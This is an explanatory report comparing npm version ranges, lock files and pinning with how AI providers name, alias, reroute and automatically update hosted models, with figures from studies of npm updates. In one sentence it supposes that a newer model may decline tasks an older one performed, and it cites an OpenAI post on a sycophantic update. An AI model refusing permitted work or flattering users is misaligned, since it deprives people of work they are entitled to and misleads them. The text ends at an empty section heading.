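# Version ranges, pinning and automatic updates: can they prevent unwanted behaviour changes in deployed AI systems?

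## How npm version ranges and lock files decide what gets installed

A dependency is a component made by someone else that a system needs in order to run. Nearly all software has dependencies, because a programmer who wants to read dates or draw charts will usually install code that another person has written. That person keeps changing the code to fix faults or add functions, and users can either accept each new release automatically or stay on the version they have until somebody chooses to move. Organisations that build products on AI models, and on the outside tools those models call, face the same decision about components whose behaviour is harder to describe. Much of the vocabulary comes from programmers, who faced the decision first.

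npm is the standard package manager for JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, which also runs on servers through a program named Node.js. A package manager finds, downloads and installs dependencies, and for each one it has to pick a single version from the dozens that may exist. npm works from two files when it does this. People write one of them, npm generates the other, and the installed version depends on how the two fit together.

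### Packages, registries and transitive dependencies

npm's documentation for its install command defines a package as a folder containing a program and a `package.json` file that describes it. A compressed archive of such a folder also counts as a package, and authors publish these archives to a registry, a server that stores the released versions of many packages and supplies them on request. A name and version together identify one release, so `dates@1.2.3` means version 1.2.3 of a made-up package named `dates`. The registry also stores tags, which are labels that an author can move from one version to another. A developer who types `npm install dates` without a version usually gets whichever release has the tag `latest` at that moment.

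An application that uses packages has a `package.json` of its own. Its `dependencies` entry pairs each package name with a version range, a rule about which releases the project accepts:

```
"dependencies": { "dates": "^1.2.3" }
```

npm reads this entry, fetches a suitable release of `dates` from the registry and unpacks it into a folder named `node_modules`. The job does not end there, since `dates` comes with a `package.json` too, which may list a package named `zones`, which may list others again. For the application, `zones` is a transitive dependency: a dependency of a dependency, which the developer did not choose directly and may never have heard of. npm installs the lot.

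Sometimes the requirements clash. In an example from the same documentation, project A needs packages B and C, B needs version 1 of a package D, and C needs version 2 of it. npm then installs both copies of D, one at the top of `node_modules` and the other in a private folder under C. Programmers call the whole structure the dependency tree, and npm may build a different tree if a developer requests the same two dependencies in a different order.

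### What the version numbers mean

A published npm package has a three-part version number, MAJOR.MINOR.PATCH. The numbering follows semantic versioning, a convention that GitHub cofounder Tom Preston-Werner set out in *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0* to address two problems that programmers call "dependency hell". If projects state their requirements too tightly, nobody can upgrade one package without waiting for new releases of every package that depends on it. If they state them too loosely, they assume compatibility with more future versions than is reasonable. Semantic versioning tries to solve both problems by making the version number indicate compatibility.

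An author who follows the convention must first declare a public API (application programming interface), meaning the functions, inputs and outputs that other programs may rely on. From then on, the author raises

- MAJOR for a release with incompatible changes to the public API (1.2.3 becomes 2.0.0);
- MINOR for a release that adds functions in a backward compatible way (1.2.3 becomes 1.3.0);
- PATCH for a release that contains only backward compatible bug fixes (1.2.3 becomes 1.2.4).

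Everything to the right of the raised number goes back to zero. Each part is a whole number and the dots are not decimal points, so 1.10.0 comes after 1.9.0. A label such as 1.0.0-beta marks a pre-release, which ranks below 1.0.0 and may be unstable. Versions that begin with zero (0.y.z) are for initial development, when anything may change at any time. Once an author has released a version, its contents must never change, so that its number always refers to the same thing. Even a small correction needs a new number.

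A version number reflects the author's judgement about a declared API and doesn't fully describe how the code behaves. The specification defines a bug fix as an internal change that corrects incorrect behaviour. A PATCH release is therefore supposed to change what the code does, in a way the author considers correct, and a program that relied on the old fault can stop working even though the release followed the rules. npm doesn't check the author's judgement. According to its *package.json* documentation, npm only has to be able to parse the version, and its guide for package authors recommends semantic versioning without enforcing it. Whether a version number warns users of a breaking change therefore depends on the author's care, and how often it fails to do so is an empirical question.

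### Version ranges

*Semantic Versioning 2.0.0* defines version numbers but provides no shorthand for writing ranges. In its example, a library called Firetruck that needs a function introduced in version 3.1.0 of a package called Ladder can safely accept any Ladder version from 3.1.0 up to, but not including, 4.0.0. npm added a shorthand for such conditions. Its *semver* library, which reads version numbers, uses the specification's definition of a version but has its own definition of ranges. NodeSource's *semver a primer* also attributes the tilde and caret shorthand to the Node.js implementation.

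A range in this notation is a set of comparisons that a version must satisfy, such as `>=1.2.3 <2.0.0`. The short forms all expand into comparisons.

| Range | Name | Releases it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| `1.2.3` | exact version | 1.2.3 only |
| `~1.2.3` | tilde | from 1.2.3 up to, but not including, 1.3.0 |
| `^1.2.3` | caret | from 1.2.3 up to, but not including, 2.0.0 |
| `*` | star | any version that is not a pre-release |
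| `^0.2.3` | caret below 1.0.0 | from 0.2.3 up to, but not including, 0.3.0 |
| `^0.0.3` | caret below 0.1.0 | 0.0.3 only |

The last two rows follow from the exact definition of the caret, which accepts any change that leaves the left-most non-zero number as it is. For 1.2.3 that number is the 1, so MINOR and PATCH may both rise. For 0.2.3 it is the 2, so only PATCH may rise, and the caret means the same as the tilde. For 0.0.3 it is the 3, so no number may rise.

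npm's documentation justifies this special treatment of early versions by pointing out that many authors raise the middle number of a 0.x version when they make a breaking change. The caret rule works as if all authors did this. The specification doesn't support that assumption, and under it 0.2.4 might break everything that worked with 0.2.3.

When a developer adds a package with `npm install`, npm by default writes the installed version into `package.json` with a caret in front, according to npm's blog. The option `--save-exact` leaves the caret out. A developer can also write a tag such as `latest` instead of a range, and the project then accepts whatever version the tag points at. A range includes a pre-release only if the range itself names a pre-release with the same three version numbers. The reasoning is that someone who accepted the risk of one unfinished version has not accepted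 the risk of the next.

Several releases often satisfy the same range. npm then chooses the one tagged `latest` if it falls within the range, and otherwise the highest version that does, as the examples in npm's documentation for its update command show. A project can also exclude recent releases with the setting `min-release-age=7`, which limits npm to versions that have been available for more than seven days. If this setting blocks a security fix that `npm audit fix` would have installed, npm keeps the vulnerable version and prints a warning, unless the developer has exempted that package.

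### One project under install, ci and update

Suppose a developer starts an application when 1.2.3 is the newest release of `dates`, and `package.json` contains the range `^1.2.3`. Over the following weeks, the package's maintainer releases 1.2.4, then 1.3.0, then 2.0.0.

If the project has no lock file, the version installed depends on when someone runs `npm install`. A colleague who copies the project to a new machine and runs the command after the first of these releases gets 1.2.4. Another who does the same after all three gets 1.3.0, the highest version below 2.0.0. They have identical copies of `package.json` but are running different code, and if a fault appears on only one machine, they won't find the reason in the project's own files.

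A lock file removes the difference. npm's lock file has the name `package-lock.json`, and npm writes it by default whenever it changes `node_modules` or `package.json`. Suppose that the developer's first installation recorded `dates` 1.2.3 there, and that the developer stored the file with the project's source code. With all three newer releases now in the registry, the commands give these results on a new machine:

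| Starting point | Command | Version of `dates` installed | Effect on the lock file |
|---|---|---|---|
| `^1.2.3`, no lock file | `npm install` | 1.3.0 | npm creates it, with 1.3.0 |
| `^1.2.3`, no lock file | `npm ci` | none: npm stops with an error | none |
| `^1.2.3`, lock file at 1.2.3 | `npm install` | 1.2.3 | stays at 1.2.3 |
| `^1.2.3`, lock file at 1.2.3 | `npm ci` | 1.2.3 | stays at 1.2.3 |
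| `^1.2.3`, lock file at 1.2.3 | `npm update` | 1.3.0 | moves to 1.3.0 |
| range edited to `^2.0.0`, lock file at 1.2.3 | `npm install` | 2.0.0 | moves to 2.0.0 |
| range edited to `^2.0.0`, lock file at 1.2.3 | `npm ci` | none: npm stops with an error | none |

When run without a package name, `npm install` checks whether the versions in the lock file satisfy the ranges in `package.json`. If they do, npm installs exactly those versions, even if the ranges allow newer ones. If not, it finds new versions that fit the ranges and updates the lock file. Editing a range therefore changes the installed code only if the new range excludes the version already in use. Changing `^1.2.3` to `~1.2.3` would leave `dates` at 1.2.3, because 1.2.3 satisfies both, and npm would only record the new range in the lock file.

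`npm ci`, short for "clean install", is stricter than `npm install` and is meant for automated settings such as test machines and deployment. It requires a lock file, and it deletes any existing `node_modules` folder before it starts, which removes any manual changes made there. If the lock file and `package.json` disagree, `npm ci` stops with an error, whereas `npm install` would fix the mismatch. `npm ci` never writes to either file. A server that uses it can therefore fail to install its packages, but it cannot move to a newer version unless someone has changed the lock file.

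`npm update` moves packages to the newest versions that their ranges permit and records the result in the lock file. It leaves `^1.2.3` unchanged in `package.json` unless the developer adds `--save`. In the example, it installs `dates` 1.3.0. To get 2.0.0, someone has to edit the range or request that version by name with `npm install dates@2.0.0`. Other packages' ranges can also limit the update. If the application used a calendar package that accepted only `~1.2.3` of `dates`, `npm update` would install 1.2.4 for both, since npm keeps a single copy wherever one version satisfies every requirement in the tree.

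When a developer installs a tool globally, for use anywhere on a machine rather than in one project, no `package.json` range limits its updates. `npm update -g` installs whichever version `latest` points to, even if that means downgrading the tool.

### What a lock file records, and whom it binds

*The package-lock.json guide* gives an example in which a project sets the range `^5.6.0` for the web framework Fastify. That range would allow a later installation to use 5.7.0 or 5.8.1, but the lock file records the version npm actually selected, 5.6.0. According to npm's *package-lock.json* documentation, each entry in the lock file holds the exact version, the address from which npm obtained the package, and an integrity hash. The file has an entry for every package in the tree, including transitive dependencies, listed by its location in `node_modules`, so the next installation can reproduce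 the same tree even if newer versions have been published.

The integrity hash is a short string computed by a standard formula from the contents of the downloaded archive. Changing a single character in the package would give a different string. npm repeats the calculation on what it downloads and refuses an archive that does not match. The specification's rule against altering a released version relies on authors to follow it, but the hash lets the user's machine detect a violation. For a dependency that comes from a code repository instead of the registry, the lock file records the identifier of one exact commit, a saved state of the code, so later changes to the repository do not affect the installation.

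Developers normally store the lock file with the source code, so teammates, test machines and servers all read the same copy. This also gives the project a history of its installed versions. Developers can restore last month's dependency tree, and a reviewer can see from the file's changes, for example, that an update to one package brought in new versions of eleven others.

Some packages run a script during installation, and the archive hash in the lock file does not cover files that the script downloads. npm 12, the current major version, blocks these scripts with a warning unless the project has approved them. The lock file also does not fix the version of Node.js that runs the code. A package can state which versions it supports, but by default npm only warns about a mismatch.

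Writing exact versions in `package.json`, as in `"dates": "1.2.3"`, does not replace a lock file, because it fixes the version of `dates` but not of its dependency `zones`. The `package.json` published with `dates` 1.2.3 contains a range for `zones`, perhaps `^3.0.0`, and without a lock file each fresh installation applies that range to the versions in the registry that day. The application can therefore change even when its own code and `dates` have not. An older page of npm's documentation uses this case to explain why lock files exist. It points out that if package A depends on B, B depends on C, and different people write A and B, A's author has no way to refuse new versions of C. The `overrides` field of `package.json` now lets a developer force a given version of a transitive dependency, but the developer has to name each package, and a dependency tree can contain hundreds.

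A lock file applies only to the project that contains it. The maintainer of `dates` may keep one and therefore test every release against `zones` 3.0.2, but npm leaves `package-lock.json` out of every package it publishes, and the maintainer cannot include it. The application's developer receives only the range `^3.0.0`, and npm chooses a version of `zones` afresh when it first builds the application's dependency tree. The maintainer and users of `dates` may therefore run it with different versions of `zones`, even though each lock file correctly records what is installed on its own machine.

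The one exception, until npm 12, was `npm-shrinkwrap.json`, a file in the same format as the lock file that could be published with a package. npm advised against publishing it except in cases such as command-line tools, which people run rather than build upon. npm 12 ignores the file inside dependencies. Package authors who want to control the versions beneath their package can still specify exact versions for their direct dependencies, or use the `bundleDependencies` field to include copies of dependencies in the published archive. They cannot use the `overrides` field for this, because npm applies it only in the project at the root of the tree.

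Pinning a dependency means specifying one exact version, which stays in use until someone changes it. An exact version in `package.json` pins one package. A lock file used with `npm ci` pins the whole dependency tree, while the ranges stay in `package.json` and apply when someone runs `npm update`. Projects commonly use ranges to define which changes are acceptable and a lock file to record which versions are in use.

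## How AI providers name and update their models

A deployer, the organisation that runs a product built on someone else's model or tool, often never receives a copy of the commercial AI model it uses. The provider keeps the model on its own servers, and the deployer's program sends requests to them over the internet, each containing some text and the name of the model that should answer. The name has to determine both which model runs and when that model may change, while an npm project uses a version range and a lock file together to control these things for its code.

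Some model names identify a snapshot, which is one fixed release. Others are aliases, which the provider can point at a newer snapshot without any change by the user. Nobody can reliably tell the two apart from the name alone. For example, `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot, while `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias.

### Names that stay with one snapshot

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has the plainest rule. According to its *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID identifies a single snapshot, and the company releases updated versions under new IDs rather than changing the weights or configuration behind an existing one. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to turn a request into an answer. The guarantee does not cover the serving stack, which is everything around the weights that affects the output, such as routing, safety classifiers and sampling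 code.

Before the 4.6 generation, Anthropic put a date in each model ID, as in `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`. It then dropped the date, so `claude-sonnet-4-6` is the complete ID of one snapshot. The first release of a new major version has a single number in its ID, as in `claude-opus-5`. Anthropic says it is a common misconception that these dateless names point to the latest or best version. The mistake is understandable, because one generation earlier a dateless name did point to the latest snapshot.

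Sellers also use different names for the same snapshot. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock offers the September 2025 release of Sonnet 4.5 as `anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929-v1:0`, and Google Cloud puts an @ sign before the date. A deployer that switches sellers has to change the name and check that it still refers to the same release.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also dates its snapshots. One product name can cover several of them. For example, Microsoft's retirement schedule for the models it resells lists three versions of GPT-4o, dated 13 May, 6 August and 20 November 2024. A developer who writes only "GPT-4o" in a test report has not recorded which version produced the results.

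For its Gemini models, Google distinguishes four kinds of name:

- A stable name, such as `gemini-3.5-flash`, points to one specific model. Google recommends stable names for most products.
- A preview name, such as `gemini-2.5-flash-preview-09-2025`, points to a model that customers may use in products but that Google can withdraw at short notice.
- A latest name, such as `gemini-flash-latest`, is an alias for the newest release in one line of models.
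- An experimental name points to a model that Google releases to collect feedback, and it may disappear at any time.

Google says its stable models "usually don't change", which is more cautious than Anthropic's guarantee, and that qualification mattered in October 2026.

### Names that the provider can move

On Anthropic's own API, an older short name such as `claude-sonnet-4-5` points to the most recent dated snapshot of that model version. If Anthropic released a newer snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, requests using the short name would go to it, but they would never go to Sonnet 4.6.

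Google's `latest` names have no such limit and can point to a stable, preview or experimental model. Google moves the alias to each new release in the line after two weeks' notice by email. According to Google's release notes (2026), `gemini-flash-latest` was pointed at `gemini-3-flash-preview` on 21 January 2026 and at `gemini-3.5-flash` on 19 May. A program that used the alias throughout therefore ran on a preview model for four months and then on a different model, without anyone editing the program. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on the day of the switch, and the release notes list no earlier preview of it. Users who read the email apparently had two weeks to stop using the alias, but no public version of the new model to try before the switch.

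OpenAI's equivalent is `chat-latest`, which follows the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) and an earlier copy of it contain five entries for releases or updates of `chat-latest` between 5 May and 7 October 2026. In each entry, OpenAI recommends other models for production use, first GPT-5.5, then GPT-5.6 Sol, then the GPT-6 family. OpenAI also changed what the alias follows. In June it pointed to the newest "Instant" model in ChatGPT, and by August it pointed to the newest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers. Deployers using the alias were therefore exposed to both new snapshots and a new rule for choosing them.

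A provider can point an alias to a newer model even if the alias contains a version number. OpenAI released `gpt-5.3-chat-latest` on 3 March 2026 and repointed it to a newer model on 16 March. Other aliases mainly serve as shorthand or a default. When OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) in July, it made `gpt-5.6` an alias for `gpt-5.6-sol`. For the Gemini 2.0 generation, Google maintained an "auto-updated alias" on its cloud platform, `gemini-2.0-flash`, which pointed to the numbered release `gemini-2.0-flash-001`, so a deployer who wanted the fixed release had to know about the suffix.

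### Stable Gemini names that now lead elsewhere

On 8 October 2026 Google deprecated two stable models in the Gemini API, its service for developers. Since then it has automatically routed requests for `gemini-3.5-flash` to `gemini-3.6-flash`, and requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to `gemini-3.8-flash`. Google had released Gemini 3.7 Flash only eight weeks before deprecating it.

Google had already done this with a preview model in March 2026, when it shut down `gemini-3-pro-preview` and pointed the name at `gemini-3.1-pro-preview`. When Google does the same with stable names, a deployer who followed its advice and specified one model can end up using another. Such a name works as a snapshot until Google deprecates the model, and as an alias after that.

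Some substitutions involve a bigger change of model. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of Google's announcements, records that since 1 December requests for `gemini-2.5-pro` have gone to `gemini-3.8-flash`, which belongs to a later generation and to the Flash line instead of the Pro line. Google warned of breaking changes to the request format, including the removal of settings that controlled how random the answers were. From 15 December, requests for `gemini-4-argon` will go to `gemini-4-carbon`. Both accept the same request format, but Google advises customers to review their limits and time-outs before the switch, because Carbon can do more reasoning on complex tasks, which costs more and takes longer.

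Google's treatment of a model depends on which of its services the deployer uses. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), which cover its cloud platform, still listed `gemini-3.5-flash` and `gemini-3.7-flash` as supported on 16 November, more than five weeks after the Gemini API had begun to reroute them. Google says that on the cloud platform, a request for a retired model (one the provider no longer serves) typically returns an error. An error interrupts the product, but the deployer finds out at once. Rerouting keeps the product running, so a deployer who missed the announcement may not notice that the model has changed.

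### Microsoft's three update policies

Microsoft resells models from OpenAI and other developers through Foundry, a service of its Azure cloud. Customers choose a model version and, separately, when that version may change. A customer first creates a deployment, for example one that uses version 2024-08-06 of GPT-4o, and the customer's programs then send their requests to it. Each deployment has one of three update policies, which the customer can change later. The names in code style below are Microsoft's settings for these policies.

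| Policy | When Microsoft makes a newer version the default | When the current version retires |
|---|---|---|
| Opt out of automatic upgrades (`NoAutoUpgrade`) | The deployment stays on its version | The deployment stops working and returns errors |
| Upgrade when a new default appears (`OnceNewDefaultVersionAvailable`) | The deployment moves to the new default within two weeks | The deployment moves to the current default |
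| Upgrade when the current version expires (`OnceCurrentVersionExpired`) | The deployment stays on its version | The deployment moves to a newer version |

Microsoft notifies customers at least two weeks before a new version becomes the default. The previous major version stays available until Microsoft retires it, so a customer who dislikes an upgrade can temporarily go back. One Microsoft blog post recommends manual upgrades for high-risk or regulated applications, upgrades on expiry for important ones, and upgrades to each new default for low-risk ones.

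Customers may choose to upgrade only on expiry to avoid frequent changes, but the policy leaves open which version they will get, and the change can be large. Microsoft describes the replacement as the current default version in one document and as the next available version in another. A customer could read either phrase as meaning a later version of the same model. But when two GPT-4o versions retired from the Standard deployment type on 31 March 2026, Microsoft upgraded the deployments using them to GPT-5.1, even though the third GPT-4o version, from November 2024, was still in service. Microsoft had not offered GPT-5.1 in the Standard type before, and added it to eight regions to carry out the upgrade.

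The three policies also don't cover every deployment. Microsoft doesn't automatically upgrade provisioned deployments, in which customers reserve computing capacity in advance, so these customers have to migrate by hand. When Microsoft retires a preview model, it either moves every deployment to a replacement or ends the service, and customers can't opt out.

Choosing a version gives even less control over Microsoft's model router, which sends each request to one of several models according to cost and difficulty. The router has its own dated versions, but InfoQ (2026) reported in August that Microsoft had changed the set of models behind it without a new version number. Customers on the default settings gained two models they had never evaluated and lost four that might have been answering their requests. Customers who had restricted the router to their own list of models did not receive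 the new ones, because such lists exclude new models until the customer selects them.

### Comparing model names with npm ranges

Most of these arrangements have a rough counterpart in npm, though none matches exactly.

| Model name or policy | Closest npm counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot, such as `claude-sonnet-4-6` | Exact version, `1.2.3` | The provider keeps the only copy and will eventually retire it |
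| Older Anthropic alias, `claude-sonnet-4-5` | Tilde range, `~4.5.0` | No lock file, and no promise that a new snapshot only fixes faults |
| `gemini-flash-latest` or `chat-latest` | The tag `latest` in `package.json` | No lock file, so the change reaches running products |
| Stable Gemini name, such as `gemini-3.7-flash` | Exact version, until Google deprecates the model | npm does not substitute another version for an exact one |
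| Microsoft: opt out | Exact version | Stops working when the version retires |
| Microsoft: upgrade to each new default | A tag that the supplier moves | Microsoft gives notice, and the customer can go back for a while |
| Microsoft: upgrade on expiry | None | npm packages have no retirement date that could trigger an upgrade |
| Microsoft's model router | Exact version of a package, without a lock file | The customer can list the permitted models |

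A snapshot resembles an exact version because both stay in use until someone changes the name, but they differ in who holds the copy. Once npm has installed `dates` 1.2.3 on a server, the code is on that server's disk and keeps working even if the maintainer abandons the project. A snapshot stays with the provider, so the deployer depends on the provider for every request.

The older Anthropic alias comes closest to a tilde range. If the dated snapshots of Sonnet 4.5 had PATCH numbers, `~4.5.0` would accept all of them and exclude 4.6.0, just as the alias does. However, a tilde range relies on the rule that PATCH releases only fix bugs. Anthropic promises only that the alias will point to the newest snapshot with that minor version number, and states no limit on how much two such snapshots may differ.

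Names such as `gemini-flash-latest` behave like an npm tag because the publisher can point them to any release, including a new major version. A caret range of `^3.0.0` would have allowed the move from Gemini 3 Flash to 3.5 Flash in May, but would exclude version 4.

Upgrading on expiry means using an exact version for as long as it exists and then accepting the supplier's choice of successor. No npm range can express this policy. It has no direct counterpart in npm because installed packages don't expire, so a project can stay on an old version indefinitely, at its own risk.

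Microsoft's model router resembles a project that specifies `dates` 1.2.3 exactly but has no lock file, so `zones` can still change. The models behind the router are the user's transitive dependencies. Users can restrict the router to a chosen list of models, which is the closest thing to a lock file that Microsoft offers for the router.

All model aliases also differ from npm's ranges and tags in when they are resolved. npm resolves a range or tag when someone runs a command, and the lock file then preserves the result. The provider of a hosted model resolves an alias each time a request arrives, so two requests a minute apart can reach different snapshots if the provider switches the alias between them. No file on the deployer's side fixes the earlier choice. Deployers can get part of the effect of a lock file by naming a snapshot in their code and keeping that code under version control.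 They then know which model they requested on any given day and can return to an earlier one if the provider still serves it.

A deployer who requests a specific model version cannot use an integrity hash to check that they received it, as npm does for packages. npm can do this because the user's machine receives the whole package, whereas a deployer receives only the model's answers, which vary from one request to the next even when the model has not changed.

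### What the providers promise about compatibility

OpenAI applies different rules to its software and its models, according to its *API Overview*. The company promises to avoid breaking changes within a major version of its API "whenever reasonably possible", and its client libraries, the packages that programs use to send requests, follow semantic versioning. But it warns that model "prompting behavior between snapshots is subject to change". It advises developers who want consistent behaviour to use pinned model versions and to run evals, which test the model's answers on the developers' own tasks.

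A single JavaScript program can depend on both a library and a model. Its `package.json` may contain a caret range for OpenAI's library, and the developer can expect a new MINOR release to accept the same function calls. The model's name appears in the program's own code. If the developer replaces it with the name of a newer snapshot, the library will still send requests and return answers in the same format, but the new snapshot may give longer answers, follow an instruction less closely or decline a task that the old one performed.

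OpenAI has in effect declared a public API, as semantic versioning requires, for the format of requests and responses. It lists the changes that it considers backward compatible, such as adding an optional parameter, adding a property to a response or reordering the properties, so programmers know what their code should tolerate. A comparable list for the content of a model's answers would be much harder to write, because whether a change breaks a product depends on what that product relied on. A more cautious tone, for example, might improve one deployer's medical information service and ruin another's comedy scripts.

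Microsoft similarly separates the API version from the model version. Customers specify an API version, which Microsoft describes as the contract for using the model in code. This version can stay the same when the model version changes, even if the new model has different weights.

The numbers in model names are part of the product name, and providers state no compatibility rule for them. Anthropic calls the two numbers in its model IDs "major" and "minor", as semantic versioning does, but it doesn't define what kind of change raises either one. Users can tell from "4.6" that the model came after 4.5 in the same series, but they can't infer that instructions written for 4.5 will work as before.

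Recent releases show that model version numbers would be of little help to someone who read them as npm versions. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI set the default reasoning effort (how much a model works on a problem before answering) to medium and stopped supporting one form of caching, which reuses earlier input to save money. Under semantic versioning, removing a feature that customers relied on would require a new MAJOR number. GPT-6 Astra did have a new first number, and OpenAI listed several incompatibilities, including that the model no longer accepts custom values for `temperature` and `top_p`, two settings that control randomness. Google deprecated the same two settings when it released Gemini 3.6 Flash, although only the second number had risen.

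Some of the newest names don't show which model is newer. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 and Gemini 4 Carbon in November, and a developer has to read the release notes to learn that Carbon is the replacement. Semantic versioning gives any two versions a definite order, so npm can find the highest release below 2.0.0 from the version numbers alone. No program could find the newest acceptable model from names like Argon and Carbon alone, even if the providers agreed on what "acceptable" meant.

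## The case for accepting updates automatically

People who favour automatic updates argue that most updates leave users better off, because maintainers usually release new versions to fix faults or add functions. If every user has to approve a fix before it is installed, some will run the faulty code for longer than necessary and others will never replace it. An old version also becomes riskier over time, even though its code stays the same, because researchers keep finding vulnerabilities (faults that an attacker could exploit) and publishing them where attackers can read them. Pinning a dependency avoids any faults the next release may introduce, but it leaves users exposed to these published vulnerabilities.

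### How fast updates travel through npm

Pinckney, Cassano and colleagues (2023), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Semantic Versioning in NPM*, measured how well npm delivers updates. They collected everything they could obtain from npm up to October 2022, nearly 29 million versions of 2.7 million packages. To follow an update, they had to know which versions npm would have installed on a given past date. npm's rules for building a dependency tree have many special cases, and an earlier group's reimplementation of them produced the same tree as npm for only about 91% of the libraries they tried. Pinckney and colleagues instead ran npm itself, using a proxy server to remove every version published after a chosen date from the registry's replies, so npm built the tree it would have built on that date.

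For each package, the researchers took the last update before 2021 and randomly picked up to 50 packages that depended on it, directly or transitively, and were up to date just before the release. They built each dependent's dependency tree immediately after the release, then at one-day intervals until the old version was gone. In 90.09% of the 888,294 cases, the first tree already contained the new version without anyone having to edit a version range.

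The study's abstract applies this figure to critical updates such as security patches, but the sample covered updates of every kind and left out dependents that had already fallen behind. The figure shows how widely developers' version ranges let updates spread when npm builds a dependency tree from scratch. An application that installed from a lock file would have received none of these updates until somebody changed the file.

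Another 9.01% of cases had to wait for the dependent's own developer, because a range was stricter than the release required. Only 28% of these involved MAJOR releases, which ranges are supposed to hold back. The rest involved MINOR releases (40%) and PATCH releases (32%), which semantic versioning classes as safe. In a further 0.60% of cases, a package in the middle of the tree had the strict range, and the update arrived only when that package's maintainer acted. Most blocked updates got through within a day, but Pinckney and colleagues attribute this largely to people who maintain several related packages and update them together, so it is weak evidence of how quickly unrelated maintainers respond.

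Package authors also obstruct some fixes by how they number releases. Nearly all security fixes came out as PATCH releases, which most ranges accept, but the study found 358 that came out as MINOR or MAJOR releases. For example, version 1.7.0 of `xmlhttprequest` changed 892 lines, one of which fixed a serious vulnerability. A project with the range `~1.6.0` would have missed the fix.

Only 29 packages had the opposite failure, a PATCH release that introduced a known vulnerability. One was `ssri`, which checks the integrity of files. Its maintainers tried to fix a fault that let an attacker slow a program down with a specially written input, but their fix made the worst case far slower. Researchers can count only the vulnerabilities that someone has found, but on this evidence small updates fix many more than they introduce.

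The study also shows how much work manual updating would take. The average package had 168 dependencies, including transitive ones, and Pinckney and colleagues expect several of them to have new releases every day. Although most ranges allowed updates, 63% of packages had at least a quarter of their dependencies out of date when they published their own latest version. Some of that is deliberate, since developers may stay on an old MAJOR version to avoid rewriting their code.

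### Why pinning direct dependencies can add exposure

Pinning dependencies takes extra work but might make a project safer from malicious releases. He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025), in *Pinning Is Futile*, tested this by simulation on 10,000 popular npm packages and 10,000 other projects from GitHub. They took each project's `package.json` from September 2022 and made a second version without the carets and tildes, which pinned every direct dependency to the lowest version its range had allowed. They then had npm build the dependency tree for each version at five dates over the following year, assuming nobody updated anything by hand.

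| Average per project | Ranges kept | Direct dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges anywhere in the tree | 432.35 | 427.83 |
| Automatic updates since the start | 30.30 | 24.86 |
| Dependencies with a known vulnerability | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 5.96 | 8.78 |
| Packages installed in more than one version | 22.38 | 23.51 |

Each version range in the dependency tree could let in a malicious release without anyone deciding to accept it. Pinning removed about 1% of these ranges, and the number of dependencies with known vulnerabilities rose by about 27%. The benefit was small because a project can pin only the dependencies it lists itself. The median GitHub project listed 11 dependencies and had 150 transitive ones, whose ranges other people had written.

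Pinning increased exposure in large dependency trees. In a statistical model by He and colleagues, pinning changes the logarithm of the number of version ranges by −0.519 + 0.084 × ln(*n*), where *n* is the number of packages in the tree. Pinning therefore leaves about 28% fewer ranges in a tree of 10 packages, about 9% fewer with 161 packages (the median project's total), and about 13% more with 2,000. The effect switches from a decrease to an increase at 498 packages, and 26% of the GitHub projects had at least that many.

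The increase comes from the way npm shares copies of packages. Suppose an application accepts `^1.2.3` of `dates` and also has a range for a calendar package, which accepts `^1.3.0` of `dates`. Each version of `dates` has three dependencies, all with ranges. A single copy of `dates` 1.3.0 satisfies both ranges for `dates`, and the tree contains six ranges: two from the application, one from the calendar package and three from `dates`. If the application pins both direct dependencies, with `dates` at 1.2.3, its two ranges disappear. But the calendar package cannot use 1.2.3, so npm installs 1.3.0 as well. The two copies of `dates` have three ranges each, and the calendar package's range brings the total to seven, so an attacker has one more way in even though the developer pinned everything they could.

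The simulation tests pinning under unfavourable conditions, with the lowest permitted versions and a year without updates. A team that pinned current versions and reviewed them monthly would have fewer known vulnerabilities. The counts also don't reflect differences in risk. He and colleagues point out that many vulnerabilities are hard to exploit, whereas malicious code can do harm as soon as it is installed.

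He and colleagues present evidence against pinning direct dependencies alone, not a general argument for automatic updates. They advise application developers to store a lock file with their code, as 44% of the GitHub projects did. A lock file keeps new releases out of the whole dependency tree.

They do think checking works better at a few central points than in every project separately. In a second simulation, the maintainers of 100 well-chosen packages pinned their dependencies and promptly reviewed each update. This cut the average spread of an attack on a major package by 30%. The reduction was 76% if those maintainers could also pass their whole pinned tree on to their users, which npm does not allow. Both figures assume that the reviewers recognise every malicious release. If they do, a few people's work protects everyone who takes updates from them, and most users never have to examine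 a release.

### The argument applied to models

The provider of a hosted model already trains, tests and serves it centrally. Newer models are also usually better on average. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in April 2025, for example, it reported in its *Model Release Notes* that outside experts had found 20% fewer major errors than with its predecessor, o1, on difficult real-world tasks. A newer model can still do worse on some tasks, but a deployer with no particular reason to expect that on its own tasks would do well to switch. Providers encourage this, and Microsoft will switch customers who choose one of its automatic policies.

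The argument for automatic updates is strongest when they fix safety faults. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI began updating GPT-5 Instant for ChatGPT users so that it would better recognise signs of mental and emotional distress. Someone in distress is unlikely to look for a newer version of the model before typing, but an automatic update gives them one anyway.

Deployers can benefit in the same way. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. The model names stayed the same and customers received the fix automatically, although OpenAI advised those who used images to rerun their evaluations.

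The comparison with npm is weaker where an update changes many things at once. An npm author can put a single fix in a PATCH release. OpenAI often tests many small training changes separately and then combines them into one updated model, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A deployer who wants the better response to distress has to take the new tone and formatting too. OpenAI may also be unable to list the differences. When it updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it wrote that it would like to explain exactly how the responses had changed, but that measuring and communicating such changes was still a research problem. It also does not recommend its automatically updated alias, `chat-latest`, for production.

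### Two updates that did harm

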